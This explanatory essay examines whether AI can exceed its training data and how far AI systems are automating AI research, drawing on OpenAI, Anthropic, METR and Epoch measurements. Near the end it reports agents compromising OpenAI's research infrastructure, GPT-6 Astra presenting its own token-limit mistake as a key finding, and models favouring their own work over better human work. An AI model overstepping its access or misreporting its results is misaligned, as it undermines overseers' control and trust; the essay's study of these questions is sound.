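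The quasi-Riemann proof bears on the abstraction barrier, the supposed inability of AI to form concepts that people don't already have. The proof is compatible with that barrier, but it shows that the barrier, if it exists, would be less restrictive than it sounds. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The quasi-Riemann proof has now gone a long way towards that goal through connections alone.

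The known ideas also included recent work by other AI systems. Mowshowitz reports that the timeline in Alpöge's letter begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November. A model can use such a result by reading it, without further training, so what it can discover depends partly on what it has been given to read.

### Long reasoning and many attempts

These systems also had far more computing time per problem than most models in pass@k experiments. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that it came from 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model. If each agent had independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, at least one would have succeeded 63% of the time. In a test of the same model with 1,024 attempts, every attempt would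 have failed about 90% of the time. This is only a rough guide because real agents share their work, but it shows how a model could make a discovery outside its measured range.

Not all discoveries use as many tokens as the AES attack, which used about a billion. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to try the Riemann hypothesis, had failed to prove it but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude produced 31 million tokens over two sessions, and all 650 ideas from the first session failed. Yue and colleagues' largest tests allowed up to 17 million tokens per problem, split across 1,024 separate answers. Claude's two sessions used nearly twice that limit, and the AES attack used about 60 times as much.

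A model can achieve much more with the same number of tokens in one long investigation than in separate answers, because it can build on its earlier work. While Claude was looking for the HAWK attack, one agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. In separate attempts, the model would have had to rediscover the idea each time. Programs and proof checkers also help, because they let a model confirm one step before it tries the next.

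In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that most of the gain from reasoning training came from this extra computing at answer time. When developers first turned base models into reasoning models, reinforcement learning somewhat improved answers of the same length, but a larger gain came from letting the models reason for much longer, about 30 times longer in one of Ord's examples.

Ord then compared the two ways of spending more computing, using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1. On AIME problems, 100 times as much reasoning at answer time took the score from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it went from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so matching the benefit of n times as much reasoning takes about n² times as much training:

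| Increase in reasoning at answer time | Increase in reinforcement learning for the same gain |
|---|---|
| 3 times | about 10 times |
| 10 times | 100 times |
| 100 times | 10,000 times |

OpenAI's next model, o3, fitted the pattern. OpenAI trained it with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 could match its scores by using about three times as many tokens.

These estimates are more than a year old and stop at GPT-5. They also depend on a few benchmarks and on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the compute axis. Yang's comparison of released models with their starting versions is newer and supports a similar conclusion. But neither estimate covers the models behind the 2026 discoveries, and developers may have trained those models more efficiently.

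Even if Ord's estimates still hold, they don't show that reinforcement learning taught the models nothing new. Extra reasoning helps only if a model can use it well, and Ord credits reinforcement learning with making long chains of thought productive. A base model with 60 hours to attack HAWK might repeat itself or settle for a plausible wrong answer. Mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts, so pretraining text probably contains few complete examples of someone working through hundreds of them. Reinforcement learning may plausibly teach models to recover from failure, or at least to do so far more reliably.

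Better pretraining might also explain the discoveries. Anthropic says that in one year language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. Developers can change the base model, the reinforcement learning and the software around the model in that time, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

### The missing comparison

The direct test would be to give the base model and the trained model the same problem, papers, tools, total computing and human guidance (if any), then compare how often each succeeds.

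Suppose the trained model found the HAWK attack in one of every five runs and the base model in one of every 500. At $100,000 per run, finding the attack would cost about $500,000 with the trained model and $50 million with the base model. A large company could afford either, so the attack would arguably be below the base model's ceiling, though reinforcement learning would have made it 100 times cheaper to find. If the base model needed a billion runs, the attack would be far above its ceiling.

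If the base model succeeded, a network trained mainly to imitate human text could discover things no human knew, so the human-data limit would not hold even without reinforcement learning. If the base model failed, these discoveries would be the clearest evidence so far that training can take a model past its elicitation ceiling.

Cost is an obstacle. If the base model failed in all of 100 runs, the experimenters would have spent $10 million and could conclude only that its success rate was probably below 3%. They would also need to know how often the trained model succeeds, which they can't tell from a single discovery.

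A fair comparison is also hard to make. A base model may not follow instructions or operate tools, so it needs careful prompting or some extra training. If that training uses records of the finished model at work, it may teach the base model the skills being tested. With too little help, the base model may fail only because it can't operate the software. The amount of help matters a lot, since even a fully trained model in the AES project needed encouragement before it would try.

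The Riemann case is even harder to repeat. Alpöge now knows how the proof works, so he can't guide a second model as he guided the first. His original messages would make little sense as replies to a different model's output. The proof is also public now, so a laboratory would have to deny the base model access to anything published after the original work began.

Anthropic's account of the HAWK attack doesn't include a run with the base model. It gives the cost, the tools and the human's role, but not how much reinforcement learning Claude Mythos Preview had received or on what problems. Laboratories often keep such details confidential. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a model had practised on thousands of similar cryptographic problems or was applying more general skills.

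Testing single steps would cost far less than repeating the whole project. Anthropic has published Claude's written reasoning from the session that produced the key idea for the AES attack. Its researchers could give the base model that text up to just before the idea appears, sample thousands of continuations and count how many contain it. A high count would show that the base model could take the decisive step from that point, but the trained model would still have written the reasoning that led up to it.

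## What measurements of automated AI research show

If AI systems can already help design better base models, a ceiling on any one base model matters much less. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much of their research their own models do, and METR has examined some of Anthropic's evidence with inside access. The models do a large share of the work, and at Anthropic they have probably sped up progress. Nobody has yet shown that each improvement makes the next one easier.

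### Work, acceleration and recursion

An AI system does research work when it completes tasks that a researcher would otherwise do. It accelerates research when better AI systems arrive sooner than they would without its help. Improvement is recursive when each gain makes the system better at producing the next.

If a laboratory's experiments spend most of the week waiting for chips, agents could write all of its code and the next model would still arrive no sooner. If agents cut the time between models from twelve months to six and it stayed at six, development would have accelerated without becoming recursive. It would be recursive if the model that arrived after six months then helped to finish its successor in four, and if the extra saving came from the better model and not from new chips or more staff.

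Companies know more about the work agents do than about acceleration or recursion, because agents leave records of their work. To measure acceleration, companies have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. Recursion is even harder to measure, because it requires comparing how well successive AI systems do research.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the share of delegated research tasks the company's agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

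An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how the company measured success up to July. An AI agent classified researchers' requests as successes or failures, and OpenAI sorted them by how long a person was estimated to need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which tilts the figures towards work that is easy to check, such as fixing a crash, over work like choosing a research direction, which may take months to evaluate.

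The task mix also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. For example, if agents always succeeded at 70% of easier tasks and 10% of harder ones, raising the share of easier tasks from 22% to 60% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September data make this extreme case unlikely, because researchers were handing over more long and high-level tasks as the year went on. But the published rates can't show how much of the improvement came from better agents and how much from better delegation.

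Success rates also vary widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run but failed 75% of those involving complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

Completing 46% of these tasks is far less than doing 46% of the research. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. In the first half of the year, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so the November figures for unaided work are more impressive than they may look.

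In interviews, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. This bears directly on whether automated research can get around the limit set by pretraining, because an agent that contributes to pretraining is helping to replace the model that limits it. The evidence is only the researchers' testimony, however, and it doesn't establish how much of the insight came from Codex or whether people would have reached it a few weeks later.

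### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives that company's account. Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and that this already speeds up its work. It doesn't think its models can yet design and develop their own successors, and it calls recursive self-improvement possible but not inevitable. Its engineers produce about eight times as much code as they used to, a figure that Anthropic says overstates the real gain. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* adds that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. (It also suspects some marketing, and reads the main message as a need for more computing power.)

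In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research. Let β be the share of a researcher's time that went into coding before AI, and M the factor by which code output has grown. In a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas production function, the researcher's total output grows by a factor of

M^β

With M = 8 and β = 50%, the formula gives a gain of 2.83. The other models METR tried also gave gains of more than 2. If coding took only a quarter of the time, the same formula would give 1.68. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before agents wrote most of the code. If half of the new code were padding, M would be 4, and with β still at 50% the gain would fall to 2.

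A researcher who gets 2.8 times as much done does not make AI progress 2.8 times faster, because experiments also need chips. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own code and experiment counts. Its experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its computing power had also grown a lot.

More direct ways of measuring productivity have problems too. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Another method is a controlled trial that allows AI on some tasks and forbids it on others. In a February update on such a trial, METR (2026) quotes developers who were reluctant to include tasks they might have to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so leaving them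 out makes it look less useful than it is.

OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means that 60% of the team with agents would do as well as the whole team without them, which implies that agents raise each person's output by about two-thirds. The trade was hypothetical, but the answer is of the same order of magnitude as the other estimates.

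### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

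The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. As with Ord's chess ratings, "twice as fast" means gaining twice as many points on one particular scale in the same amount of time.

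*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.18, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6 rather than 2. For the lower estimate, a rise to 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3. The 80% is a judgement, since METR couldn't compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company working without Claude.

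A single jump in ability could also look like acceleration, and Anthropic introduced a stronger family of models, Mythos, during this period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace could fit the data from the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. That would still be an acceleration, but smaller than the headline figure, and the slope after the jump is what matters for forecasting.

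Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR's outside judgement is credible, and it could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the redacted material. But METR also says that much of this material has several plausible interpretations.

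The exact size of the speedup matters for Anthropic's safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a fuller report that METR was allowed to read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

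### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A doubling of the pace is compatible with recursion, but a single change of slope can't establish it. If AI help caused only a one-time doubling of research speed, the index would rise along a steeper straight line, whereas recursion should keep making the line steeper.

Even if progress sped up, that would not by itself show that newer agents were better at research than old ones, because laboratories are also buying far more AI labour as the AI improves. The extra labour alone could speed up progress for a while. OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. The agents' total running time rose from about three working days for each human working day to nearly six.

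METR's faster trend begins in October 2025, but Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Anthropic's own index as reported by The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings. Research also takes months to show up in a finished model. Much of the early acceleration must therefore have come from lighter kinds of assistance or from something other than AI, and METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Any effect of Claude leading a quarter of the work would mostly appear in later models.

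METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though the analysis behind this finding is redacted. OpenAI is more guarded, expecting the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. Security problems can also cause delays. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Such delays limit how short the generation time in Ord's model can get.

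A controlled experiment could test for recursion without waiting for the next few models, and *AI4AI-Bench* (August 2026) already has some of what it would need. The benchmark gives a coding agent a frozen research codebase and four hours on a GPU to change the training algorithm so that it works measurably better. Agents sometimes succeed, but not reliably, and their success depends heavily on how much reasoning they are allowed. The benchmark doesn't show whether an agent that has itself been improved would be better at improving AI training.

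Weco's AIDE² experiment comes closer in design, because one agent rewrites another. If the rewritten agent scores higher on its tasks, the rewriting has improved it. But *Recursive Self-Improvement* rightly distinguishes this improvement from recursion, which needs a separate measure. To show recursion, the rewritten agent would have to take over the rewriting and do it better than the agent it replaced.

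A fair version of that test would give both agents the same third system to improve, with the same chips, time and token budget. If the old agent raises the system's score by 4 points on average and the new one by 6, the new agent is better at improving AI systems. The common starting point matters because an agent that works on its own latest version has already found the easy changes, so it faces a harder problem each round. The experimenters would also need to repeat the comparison with several successive agents. Improvement that is recursive at first can still stop if each new agent's advantage over the last shrinks from 2 points to 1 and then to nothing.

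*Recursive Self-Improvement* sets a stricter requirement, that an open-ended process also get better at judging its own changes, and finds little public evidence of this. The requirement seems too strict as a definition, since an agent with a fixed and reliable test could still get better at finding improvements. But it is reasonable to worry that the process would not last without better judgment, for the same reasons that self-judged training levels off.

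If the agents change only the software around a fixed model, a positive result would also provide little evidence about the elicitation ceiling. Tests that let the agents alter training, such as *AI4AI-Bench*, are slower but more relevant.

### What the uneven results say about the ceiling

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on the work its own employees do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. They count this as failure, because an employee who handed in such work would have to redo it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. Dropping tasks once models can do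 them makes progress look slower than it is.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any loop in which a model judges its own research.

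If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what pretraining supplied, one would expect models to reuse existing ideas. Relying on a first attempt is a different kind of failure, and it means that the test may understate what the models can do, because a model that never tries a second approach might still be able to find one. In the AES project, for example, a few encouraging messages were enough to keep Claude working.

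One of the October mistakes is hard to blame on missing knowledge. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. It had all the facts it needed, and would probably have recognised the problem if somebody had asked whether the token limit was too low.

Training coverage is one of several possible explanations for the gap between OpenAI's 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code, though not an obvious one. Public repositories contain plenty of software for running language models, while records of large training runs are mostly private, so pretraining alone should, if anything, help more with inference code. However, OpenAI may have trained its models on its own records, which could have helped more with monitoring.

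Feedback may matter more. A failing training run usually produces a visible warning, such as a sudden rise in the loss, whereas a change to inference code might work in a small test and fail under heavy traffic. Changing inference code may also be harder because the agent has to understand a large internal codebase and undocumented decisions, and because a realistic test may tie up many expensive chips. The two success rates may not be comparable, since most training runs are presumably healthy most of the time, and an agent that keeps reporting that nothing is wrong will usually be right.

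Repeated attempts at the same tasks would rule out some of these explanations. OpenAI's overall success rate would be 25% whether the agent had a one-in-four chance on every task or always solved a quarter of the tasks and never solved the rest. In the first case, the agent would solve about 94% of the tasks at least once in ten independent attempts, and the problem would be reliability, which reinforcement learning is good at fixing. In the second case, it would still solve only 25% after ten attempts.

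For the tasks that the agent keeps failing, researchers could hold the model fixed and change one condition at a time:

| What the agent gets | What a large improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Internal documents and a colleague's notes | it lacked context |
| A quick, realistic test of each part | it lacked feedback |
| More chips and time for experiments | cost was holding it back |
| Training on worked solutions to similar tasks | its training had not covered the skill |

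Several of these could be true at once, so some agents should get all of the first three kinds of help together. If they still failed in a thousand attempts but succeeded after training on worked solutions, that would be good evidence of a gap in coverage. To find out whether reinforcement learning had already taken the model past its base, the researchers would have to give the base model the same tasks and help.

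Another useful comparison would be with a skilled engineer in their first week at OpenAI. If the newcomer also failed three-quarters of the inference tasks, the agent's failures would be due less to a limit on language models than to how much anyone has to learn about the company's systems before changing them safely.
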